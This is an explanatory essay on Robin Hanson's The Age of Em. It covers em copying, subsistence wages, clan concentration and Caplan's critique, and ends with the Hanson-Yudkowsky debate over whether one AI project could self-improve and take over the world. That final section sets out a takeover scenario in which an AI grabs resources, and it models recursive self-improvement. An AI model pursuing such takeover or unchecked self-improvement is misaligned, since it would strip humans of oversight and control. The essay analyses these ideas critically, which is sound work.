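# Robin Hanson's Age of Em: an economy of brain emulations with no single ruler

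## Brain emulations and the world of The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, is about what society would look like if engineers learned to copy human brains into computers before anyone learned to write software as capable as a person. Hanson describes a world of billions, perhaps trillions, of copied minds, which he calls "ems", short for brain emulations. They crowd into a few enormous cities, work hard for very little pay, and multiply so fast that the economy doubles every month or so. Families of copies, firms and city-states compete, and none of them gains control of the rest. By contrast, many people who write about advanced AI expect the first group to master it to rule everyone else.

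### What an em is

Hanson defines a brain emulation, or "em," as a computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, someone scans the brain, records the features and connections of its cells, and builds a model that processes signals according to them. A good enough em responds to what it sees and hears in nearly the way the original person would. One could talk with it and persuade it to do a job.

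In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, a conversation with the writer Andy Fitch, Hanson compared brain emulation to moving software from an old computer to a new one. You could write a new program that behaves the same way, but you would have to understand the original. Or you could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the original program runs on it. With an em, the brain's cells are the old computer and everything the person knows and wants is the program, so people need to understand how cells work but not how thinking works.

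Emulating a brain takes three technologies, which Hanson (2012) listed in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. The computers must be fast and highly parallel, meaning that they do many calculations at once. The scans must capture brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail. Every type of brain cell needs a model of how incoming signals turn into outgoing signals and into changes inside the cell. The scan shows where each cell is and which others it connects to, the models supply each cell's behaviour, and the computer runs them all together. Four years earlier, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson had guessed that computers and scans would be good enough within a few decades and that the cell models might well take longer. As signs of progress, he cited a model of a piece of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and a simulation by a Stockholm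 University team with 8 million. A human brain has some 86 billion. In the book, he expects ems within roughly a century.

Hanson leaves aside whether an em would be conscious or the same person as the original. His forecast of how ems would live and work only needs them to act like the people they came from.

### Copying and speed

An em's whole state is data, so it can be copied onto blank hardware. The original and the copy start with the same memories, skills and personality, then diverge. Hanson calls all the ems descended from one original human a clan. Copying also changes the economics of training, because a firm can train one em intensively and copy it as often as it likes. In the 2008 article he imagined that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

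A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task, often an hour or so of work, and that then ends or retires to a very slow speed. Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a longer-lived worker would have learned from the task is lost. In the 2012 talk he gave the example of a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers working only two hours a day. If his waking day has sixteen hours, the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing and have fourteen hours off. The scheme requires ems who do not mind ending. Hanson thinks the clans that flourish would be those whose members see a spur's end as a choice about what to remember, much as a person might shrug off a forgotten evening.

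Ems can also run at different speeds. A brain is a vast number of slow parts working at the same time, so a computer can simulate it slowly on a few processors, each handling many cells in turn, or quickly on many processors, each handling few. Ten times the hardware gives about ten times the speed, so in the chapter *Scales* Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range. An em's top speed depends partly on how fast signals can cross the simulated brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, so signal speed alone would allow a speed-up of a million or more. Hanson considers speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster.

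Because computing costs are proportional to speed, slow retirement is also cheap. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander calculated that if a year at normal speed costs $100 in computing, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, and $10 invested at one per cent pays for it indefinitely. The retired em experiences about one week every twenty years.

### The baseline scenario

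In Hanson's baseline, a simple scenario from which one can work out variations, the typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an em at this speed reacts in about a ten-thousandth. Light travels thirty kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between points fifteen kilometres apart. Ems at this speed who want to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag therefore have to keep their hardware within about fifteen kilometres of each other. This does much to explain why the baseline has a small number of tall, hot, very dense cities, in which racks of computers fill about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport fill the other half.

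Most ems work in virtual offices. Because of competition, most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and their pay barely covers hardware, energy, cooling and space. They work for half or more of their waking hours. Ordinary humans live far from the em cities and can no longer earn a living from wages. In Hanson's scenario, they retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy, and their wealth grows fast even as their share of the world's total shrinks.

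Hanson expects the em era to last one or two calendar years, based on a pattern in economic history. The forager population doubled about every quarter of a million years and the farming population about every thousand, while industrial output now doubles about every fifteen. Each of these eras has so far seen between seven and ten doublings. If the pattern holds, output in the next era will double every few weeks or months, and ten doublings will take a year or two at most. Early in the book, Hanson calls these predictions fantastic and admits that they rest on poorly understood regularities and very few data points. His second estimate of the doubling time, based on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new machinery, is also a few weeks.

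The era feels long to the ems. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences about 83 years in one calendar month, so most of its career fits within a single doubling of the economy. In two calendar years, ems at that speed live through two thousand years of history.

### From a 1994 essay to the book

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, set out the core of this scenario in the magazine *Extropy*, calling the copies "uploads". If designing a mind from scratch is very hard, he argued, computers may match the brain's raw power well before anyone can program them to think. Uploads could then come first, because copying a brain requires understanding only its smallest parts. Many copies of a few willing people would flood one occupation after another, and wages would fall. He thought the upload era would end when somebody built human-level AI at a competitive cost or learned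 to rearrange minds at will. He also argued that, without a world government or strong agreements among states, a ban would only delay uploads because some country would develop them anyway.

He returned to the subject in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, which is mainly about how much faster an economy could grow once factories can make workers. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he noted that the printed opening said he expected an upheaval, while his last draft said only that one "may" come. Late that year he argued on the same blog with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one AI project could race ahead of the world. The exchange, which also touched on emulation, is collected in a volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a short book chapter, *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists who foresee a device in some detail then fall back on amateur intuitions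 about its social effects. The 2012 talk already described the speed classes, the dense cities and the clans. The book came out in June 2016, and the revised paperback of June 2018 added four sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

### Method and assumptions

Hanson makes one strange assumption, that emulations are cheap to make, and otherwise tries to be as conventional as he can. He applies standard results from physics, engineering, economics, sociology and psychology to a world with emulations, and combines them into a single self-consistent picture. When theory doesn't settle a quantity, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis possible. He described this to Fitch as looking for the keys under the lamppost, which he thinks is what theorists usually do.

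Some of Hanson's further assumptions affect who would hold power. One is that people can copy ems but cannot usefully redesign them, because brains are complicated and will still be poorly understood when ems arrive. In the 2012 talk he called the em an opaque black box. You can run it or not, but you can't extract the part that is good at music or merge two copies that have diverged. The book allows a limited set of tweaks. A group with an early lead in emulation would therefore get more workers sooner, and perhaps faster ones, but could not make them far cleverer than a person.

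He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, extrapolating from the field's past rate of progress. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that human-level AI is three centuries, or twenty doublings of the economy, away at present rates. If ems arrive at the halfway point, ten doublings remain, which take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. Fast ems would experience those months as at least ten centuries, which Hanson considers long enough to count as an age. Without this gap, there would be no long period in which everyone needs em labour, and so no age of em. AI progress since 2016 has strained this assumption more than his others.

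Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He looks mainly at equilibrium, the state the economy settles into after the upheaval of the first ems, and discusses the transition only briefly, late in the book. He is open about the fact that this is convenient for an economist, but it makes the book less useful for judging whether power would stay divided. The confused early months seem like a single group's best chance to seize control, and the analysis mostly starts after them.

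The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), wished that Hanson had spent vastly more time getting the foundations right, or at least defending them against the alternatives. This criticism seems fair for the assumption of competition. Hanson gives reasons to expect that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI and that brains will be hard to redesign, but he assumes competitive markets largely because economists know how to analyse them.

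### One ruler or many

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government with those powers would qualify. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none controls the rest. The world of the ems is multipolar, and its powers are clans, firms and a few big city-states.

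Hanson's em economy has no single ruler first of all because he set it up that way. In the 2012 talk he called competition with low regulation "our best standard reference point" and added, "I'm not saying there won't be concentrations of power." The book briefly discusses stronger global governance as one variation. So the baseline is not by itself evidence that power would stay divided.

Hanson argues that the choice is realistic. In the opening chapters, he says that worldwide control is very hard to achieve. To stop competition and selection from shaping the future, somebody would have to control almost all reproduction everywhere and impose the rules by force, because half-measures would favour whoever was best at evading them. He thinks humanity is nowhere near able to coordinate on that scale. He also doubts that AI could improve explosively in one small place and take over.

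Hanson writes that he tries mainly "to foresee what will be, rather than what should be", and he does not mean his account as praise. In 2004 the bioethicist James Hughes called the upload scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". When the two debated it two years later, Hanson answered that his essay was mainly a forecast and that he wanted a realistic picture, attractive or not. Hughes was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that Hanson mentioned taxing the winners only as something politicians might do if voters forced them to.

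Hughes had a point, because Hanson's forecasts are not entirely separate from his preferences. Alexander similarly read part of the book as a manifesto. Hanson expects fierce competition to push ems towards efficient institutions. He thinks these include prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, and he has promoted such markets for decades. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the competitive world he predicts is also the one in which his favourite ideas do best.

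Hanson puts the chance that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the assumptions have about a one in three chance of holding, if the analysis is useless whenever they fail. Alexander found it strange to see such odds alongside two pages on how ems might swear. He also checked the longest-range success Hanson cites, a list of predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. He judged only eight of the 28 predictions to be at least somewhat correct.

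## How cheap copying sets wages and the number of clans

Hanson uses an old argument from economics to forecast that ems will earn little more than the cost of existing. If anyone can add workers to an occupation cheaply, and people keep adding them while it is profitable, pay falls until nobody gains from adding another. Hanson uses similar reasoning to explain why about a thousand clans would share most of the work. This reasoning supports the forecast about pay much better than it supports the idea that power would stay divided.

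### From one copy to a subsistence wage

In his 1994 essay, Hanson illustrated the argument with a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have her skills but not her possessions, her spouse or her job. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start in debt. It can borrow the price of its own computer, repay the loan from its earnings and still find life worthwhile.

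When an uploaded contract lawyer copies herself, one more lawyer is looking for work, so the wage drops a little. She keeps copying until the wage reaches the lowest level she would accept. Lawyers who refuse to copy themselves can't stop this, because a few uploads willing to keep copying are enough to bring the whole occupation's pay down to about the lowest that any of those uploads will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the world has more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of the lawyers are copies of one person. Wages take longer to fall in trades that no upload has practised, because copies have to learn them first.

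Hanson thought wages might stop falling when uploads decided that copies were not worth making at such low pay, or when copies could no longer cover their living costs. Wages could keep falling even though few people who would make productive uploads today would work for bare subsistence, because uploads who accept low pay make more copies, and their attitudes spread with them. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with pliable values, who are most likely to repay. Hanson still didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because he thought they would give up frills but keep any spending that raised their long-term productivity enough to cover its cost.

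Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson's mechanism works even if ems don't want a larger population. It only needs someone who profits from the next copy, whether an em, a lender or an employer, and someone will as long as a job pays more than it costs to run the worker. This answers an objection Bill Woolsey made in a comment on one of Bryan Caplan's Econlib posts. He wrote that Malthus relied on the human urge to reproduce, and asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible.

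Economic growth doesn't raise em wages for long either. Pay normally falls when the number of workers grows much faster than the factories and roads they use, because each extra worker then adds less. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes how this could happen to human wages after human-level AI. In the em economy, factories can make workers and equipment equally fast, so demand for labour may keep up. But higher demand raises pay only until enough new copies arrive to bring it back down, which takes about as long as building the computers to run them. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson even expects pay to fall during the em era, because the cost of computing falls.

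### How many competitors the argument needs

The 1994 version of the argument needs only a few willing uploads. In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities by the time people have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for em jobs and found 1,000 useful mind tweaks. A tweak is a small adjustment to an emulated brain, perhaps something like the effect of a drug that improves concentration. If every tweak worked on every person, there would be a million combinations of person and tweak. Several of them should be about equally good for most jobs, so none could demand much higher pay than the others.

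Hardware and utilities could account for as little as a quarter of an em's wage, with the rest covering training and the cost of getting ems to compete. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job falls to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

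In an example with invented numbers, running an em at human speed costs $1 an hour. Training one as a contract lawyer costs $200,000, and 100 copies of the trained em each work 10,000 hours before the training goes out of date. That adds 20 cents an hour, so an em lawyer breaks even at $1.20. When the first em arrives, human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and employers buy ten million hours a year. Each time the wage halves, employers buy twice as many hours.

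The first copies make almost $99 an hour in profit, so plenty of people will pay for more. When employers are buying 50 million hours a year, the wage is $20, and humans who can't live on that leave the trade. At 100 million hours the wage is $10, still more than eight times the hourly cost of a copy. Copying stops at about 830 million hours, when the wage has fallen to that cost, $1.20. Employers still spend a billion dollars a year, as they did at the start, but get about 83 times as much legal work for it.

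Hanson's formula includes its third item, the extra payoff, because of the training cost. Once two clans have each trained a lawyer, another copy costs either of them only $1 an hour. If they compete for customers, the price can fall to $1 and neither recovers the $200,000 it spent on training. A clan that foresees this won't train a lawyer unless it expects the price to stay higher. In the comments under an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson said he thinks clans would keep the price up by paying for training and marketing in exchange for a fraction of each copy's wages. A copy then couldn't accept a job at bare subsistence wages, because it couldn't pay the clan its share.

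One commenter there objected that an em who must choose between deletion and a wage below what the clan demands will take the lower wage, and that a single defector who copies itself is enough to wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson answered that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt, leaving only those that had them. That explains why clans would want enforceable contracts but not how they would enforce them against an escaped copy, and much depends on whether a clan's members can act together.

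The dispute also matters for competition. If each clan can hold its own copies to a set price, it works like a small cartel, and competition has to come from other clans. Hanson's formula requires only two competitors per type of job. Two may be enough to keep the price near cost, but such a market is far from the textbook model of many small sellers.

### Why about a thousand clans get most of the work

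Skilled people earn more today partly because they are scarce. In a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that copying can make even the most skilled ems as plentiful as any other kind, so most of the premium for being smarter, healthier or prettier would disappear. Pay would still vary with the cost of training. Employers who now economise on expensive lawyers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because the two would cost about the same.

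Because talented ems cost no more to hire than mediocre ones, employers mostly hire copies of a small number of originals. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members are about as elite, compared with people today, as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Everyone knows each big clan by a single name, like "John", and the big clans discriminate against less common ones. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects only a few hundred humans, or perhaps as many as a thousand, to matter as originals.

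The number of clans wouldn't shrink to one, for several reasons. Jobs differ, and the best plumber is unlikely to be the best negotiator. In 1994 Hanson noted that a big family of copies thinks alike, a handicap in trades that need creativity. The book's work teams mix people with different sources of information, and Hanson thinks ems would avoid having two members of one clan in the same social setting, because it complicates relations. A team of twenty would then need twenty clans. These reasons suggest at least dozens or hundreds of clans, though not a thousand specifically.

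Hanson's estimate of the number of clans has changed. In the 1994 essay, he imagined that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. This would happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware was already so cheap that the earliest uploads could run very fast and gain experience that latecomers lacked. So the number of clans depends on the cost of scanning, how quickly others get the chance to compete, and how many talented people there are.

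### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 100 squared, or 10,000, the maximum. Ten clans with 10% each score 100 apiece, or 1,000 in all, and a thousand clans with 0.1% each score 10 in all. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. The shares below are invented.

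| How clans divide total wages | Index | Equal clans with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clans with 0.1% each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten clans with 5% each, 990 sharing the other half equally | about 253 | about 40 |
| Ten clans with 10% each | 1,000 | 10 |
| One clan with 50%, 500 with 0.1% each | 2,505 | about 4 |
| One clan with everything | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration therefore depends on how equal the clans are, as well as on whether there are a thousand of them, as Hanson estimates. In the book, he expects labour suppliers in the em world to be more unequal than today's. *Variations* describes the leading clans slowly gaining a larger share of jobs and capital, helped by new tweaks, random changes in each clan's capital, and growing knowledge of which clans are best at which jobs. This drift may not get very far if the era lasts only a year or two of calendar time, but it weakens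 the hope that competition will keep power divided.

The index for the whole economy can also be low when each market is a monopoly. If a thousand clans each did all the work in one occupation, and every occupation were the same size, the index would be 10 for the whole economy and 10,000 for each occupation. The contract lawyers of 1994, many of them copies of one woman, are a step toward this kind of monopoly.

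The threat of losing work to other clans would hold down each clan's price. Suppose two clans, Ada and Ben, can both do contract law at an invented cost of $1.20 an hour, and Ada gets 10% more done. Employers would switch to Ben if Ada charged over 10% more than he does, so she can charge just under $1.32. Even if she did all the world's contract law, she would make only about 12 cents an hour above cost, enough to pay for six minutes of running time spent resting. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson also estimated that the best em worker could afford about an extra hour of leisure a day, or six minutes per hour. He assumed that income ratios among ems would resemble a ratio he had found in today's wealth.

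Some ems may also let anyone copy and run them. This would limit other ems' wages in the same way, since an employer could always run one of these copies instead for the cost of the hardware.

However, power can exist even where no seller is large. Naidu and Posner (2021) argue in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* that a significant part of employers' power over human workers is "frictional", meaning that it exists without artificial barriers to entry or excessive concentration of employment. Cheap copying would remove one familiar form of this power, because an employer who can get any number of workers at running cost gains nothing by hiring fewer to keep wages down. But an em that lives on its employer's computers may find it hard to leave, and an index of clan shares would not measure that difficulty.

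The index also leaves out everyone who doesn't sell labour, including the city-states. Five equal city-states would score 2,000, however many clans lived in them. A city-state that controls power, cooling and space also has leverage that a clan of lawyers lacks.

### What an equilibrium can prove

In a competitive equilibrium, entry, exit and price changes have stopped because no one would gain from a further change. In the textbook version, every buyer and seller is a price-taker, too small to affect the market price. Because this version assumes many independent sellers, it can show how they would behave, but not that they would exist or stay independent of each other.

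Hanson explicitly assumes low regulation, enough ems willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and ems who "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he likewise says his "few" uploads have to be numerous enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. The book goes on to discuss whether there would be enough entrants.

Hanson argues that a trained mind is cheap to copy because it is data. Selection favours people who are willing to copy themselves, and with a thousand originals and a thousand tweaks, the best candidate for a job shouldn't be far ahead of the next. If the assumptions hold, it is hard to see how em wages could stay high for long unless someone stopped the copying.

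We could infer little about who is in charge from low wages, though. A single government that owned every computer and every em would still gain from making another worker whenever the worker produced more than it cost to run, and it would have no reason to spend more on that worker than was needed to keep it productive. Its ems could therefore live as close to subsistence as those in Hanson's baseline.

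In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would leave one main monopolist in each industry, and that these would then merge into a few big firms that ran everything. He compares it to the common expectation that war naturally ends with one empire ruling the world. Industrial economies haven't ended up that way, which gives Hanson some support, and it would be a mistake to assume that competition always ends in monopoly. But nobody in those economies could copy the best worker in a trade a million times, so they may be a poor guide to an em economy.

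### What would break the result

Suppose Ada gets five times as much done as Ben, instead of 10% more. Employers will now pay her almost $6 an hour for work that costs her $1.20. With the same invented demand, they still spend a billion dollars a year on contract lawyers, but Ada's profit rises from about $90 million to about $800 million. If she has a similar lead in many occupations, she can buy hardware, training and other people's firms on a scale nobody else can match.

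The result therefore depends on the gap between the best clan and the second-best, and Hanson has little evidence about it. The calculation about leisure uses a ratio taken from human wealth, which isn't the same as productivity. One commenter objected that the best worker's advantage over the median worker grows rapidly as jobs get harder, and has no limit for tasks that half the population can't do at all. That is true, but the comparison with the second-best clan matters more, and a large population of candidates should contain several people near the top. When another commenter asked whether that gap would grow or shrink over time, Hanson replied that it was hard to say because there were many contrary factors.

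If one company owned the patents on the best tweaks and refused to license them, rivals with equally good originals would still fall behind, and the million combinations would shrink to the few that the company allowed. Hanson suggests that ems might change patents from a property rule, which lets the owner forbid others to use an invention, to a liability rule, which lets anyone use it and pay compensation. Owners could then no longer exclude rivals, but he offers this as one possible improvement, so the wage argument can't depend on it.

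Clan-specific brain hardware, which Hanson lists among the variations on his scenario, is another danger. If a chip designed for John ran him more cheaply than a general chip, his clan could spread the design cost over all its copies. Bigger clans would then have lower costs per worker, and small clans might be unable to catch up even with better minds.

Governments could also restrict copying. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could force em wages up, but thinks that places with such laws would lose out to competitors and that employers would evade the laws with hidden copies. Because a local limit mostly moves the work elsewhere, only a worldwide limit would keep the supply of ems down, and it would need strong surveillance. Such a limit could keep wages above Hanson's forecast, but it would not fit his world of many powers. A body that could decide how many copies of each person may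 exist anywhere on Earth would be close to what Bostrom means by a singleton.

### Caplan's docile workers

The account so far assumes that ems decide for themselves whether to make copies. Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks the people who run the scanners would decide. On Econlib in June 2016, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, described as humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If only a tiny, hand-picked group gets copied, there is no reason to expect ems to behave like ordinary people, and much of the book's detail about their families, loyalties and politics would be wrong.

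In July, Caplan (2016) argued that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would at first control which brains get copied and what conditions the copies wake up in, and with no moral or legal barrier they would choose whatever was most profitable. Owners who can't tell how much a slave can produce risk punishing people who are already doing their best. Copying would solve this, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under extreme incentives, see what they achieved, and demand as much from all the others. In another 2016 post on Econlib, he added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend resources scaring them. Ems chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel, so he expected human control to last.

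Hanson had already replied to the June criticism in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that workers have varied greatly in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. We could understand somewhat more submissive ems too. He also thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with pain. He wrote that research on motivation suggests threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work.

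Caplan answered, also in June, that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and worked in fear of death, yet they built the bomb quickly. He conceded that Soviet and Nazi labour camps were usually unproductive, but said this was because their main aim was to crush enemies.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the 23 quotations Caplan had picked and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. Both men think competition would select the most productive combinations of person, tweak, training and work habits, but they disagree about what such workers are like. Hanson wrote that the most productive people he knew were not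 remotely robot-like, and he asked Caplan for studies showing that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

In his reply to the July post, *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that because the early scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This is a good point about the first generation, but later copies are protected only if the volunteers got promises that someone would keep. Hanson's reading on the history of slavery gives his case weaker support. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) called Hanson's review "a bit too quick" and some of its statements simply wrong, although Hansen said he had no idea what an em was and took no side on that part.

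Caplan seems most persuasive about the short, standard tasks that spurs do, because an owner could compare thousands of identical copies on the same job. His case is weaker for managers and for anyone whose results take years to judge. In a comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would be leaving them alone for three or four years of their own time. He doubted that slavery had ever worked well under such conditions. Fast em overseers could do the checking, but someone would still have to trust them.

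Hanson argues that an em earns little more than it costs to run, so low wages remove most of the profit from slavery and leave owners less to fight over. This holds only while many owners compete. A single owner of the best minds could restrict the number of copies and earn well above their running costs from them, as Ada does when Ben is far behind. On Caplan's view, the number of clans is a poor guide to who has power, because a thousand clans of docile workers could belong to a thousand rival owners or to one. Caplan expected biological humans to stay in charge of politics and business, but he didn't say how many.

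## Why Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the world

The wage argument fails if one competitor gets far enough ahead of the rest. People who worry about this usually have in mind a small team whose AI learns to improve itself. If such an AI overtook the rest of the world within weeks, the team that controlled it, or the AI itself if nobody did, could dictate terms to every clan, firm and city. Hanson calls this a local intelligence explosion, and others call it "foom". He expects machine minds to make the world economy double every month or so, but he doubts that the speed-up would start in one small place and stay there long enough for its owner to take over.

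### A small team with a big idea

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's discussion of this scenario. In it, one AI system and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny by world standards. The team finds a big innovation in the AI's architecture, the overall plan for how its parts work together. The improved AI helps the team quickly find several related innovations. With all of these innovations in place, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources, innovating, or some mixture of the two. It uses this advantage to gain more resources, and within days or months it is more powerful than the whole outside economy, including all other AIs.

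For one project to outgrow the world, there must be an extremely powerful set of architectural innovations that nobody has discovered yet. One team must find it first and keep it secret while its AI grows. Hanson thinks this sounds like the plot of a super-villain comic book, and he gives fifteen reasons to doubt it.

Some of Hanson's reasons concern where progress comes from. He writes that in sixty years of AI research, architecture has made only a modest difference to how well systems perform, and that researchers propose new architectures less and less often. Better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware. Basic research doesn't produce most economic progress, nor do a few geniuses produce most research progress. Research may be underfunded, but not vastly, so a clever newcomer shouldn't expect to find many cheap breakthroughs that everyone else has missed.

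Hanson also thinks a brain handles each mental task with many separate modules, so anyone with a good set of modules does better at nearly everything. This would explain why people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, without intelligence being a single quantity that an engineer could increase. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, he noted that this pattern would appear even if the quality of each module varied independently of the others. An AI that was better at everything would therefore probably need better versions of thousands of modules, and a single discovery is unlikely to supply them all.

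The list is hard to check because only three of the fifteen reasons come with a reference. A reader commented under Muehlhauser's post that the works Hanson cites don't present nearly as strong a picture. Muehlhauser, who had called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed. Hanson had explained parts of the argument more fully in posts from November 2008 onwards.

### A company that improves its own tools

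*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) opens with Hanson's post about an imaginary company, UberTool. Engineers often use one kind of tool to improve another, and sometimes a whole set of tools can be used to improve one another. Hanson thought that no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for millions to develop its tools. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using each generation of tools to build the next. When its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will come out into the open and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of this. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something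 on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming set too low a standard.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve each other. He knew in detail what the tools would look like, and for years he ran a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key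 ones, and the small insights usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users.

Engelbart was the closest case Hanson knew of, and it shows that a team can have the right idea, the right people and a long head start and still not outgrow everyone else. But Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart failed because the people using his tools had the same brains at the end as at the beginning. Better software made the engineers a little faster, but not enough to speed up the next round of improvements much. Yudkowsky compared this to buying bonds with an interest rate so low that the payments never buy many more bonds.

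Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. The leader's advantage grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if the first to arrive can easily take and defend something valuable. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy from one another or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

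They disagreed about how much each factor would matter for AI. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

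### What changes when the improver improves itself

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between a designer and the things it designs. Natural selection has produced cats, which are far more complicated than selection itself, but genes very rarely change how selection works. Sexual reproduction is one exception, and biologists treat it as a turning point. People have invented writing and science, which help them think, but nobody has rebuilt the human brain. In both cases the designer has hardly changed while its products have improved. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would be the first designer able to improve every part of itself.

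If that is right, past growth rates are a poor guide to what follows. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, who all think at about the same speed, produced that trend. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he wrote, progress ought to speed up, though he didn't claim to know by how much. He thought forecasters do well to assume that a new project will go roughly as similar ones have, but that this method fails when the causes behind the pattern change.

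He also put the idea into equations. He takes a curve showing how far a researcher of fixed ability gets in a given time, replaces time with the system's own ability, and treats the result as the speed at which the system improves. If ability is *y* and the original curve is the square of time, the system improves at a speed of *y*². If the original curve is a logarithm, which flattens over time, the speed is only log *y*. The table shows how long two tenfold improvements would take in each case, in arbitrary units of time. The middle row is an added case in which speed is proportional to ability, as in ordinary compound growth.

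| Speed of improvement | Time for ability to go from 10 to 100 | Time from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log *y* | 24 | 147 |
| *y* | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| *y*² | 0.09 | 0.009 |

In the bottom row, each tenfold gain takes a tenth as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after a total of 0.1 units. A real system would hit some physical limit first. In the top row, the system also improves itself, but each gain takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky acknowledged that feedback doesn't have to produce explosive growth. Whether it does depends on how much better an AI gets at improving itself each time it improves.

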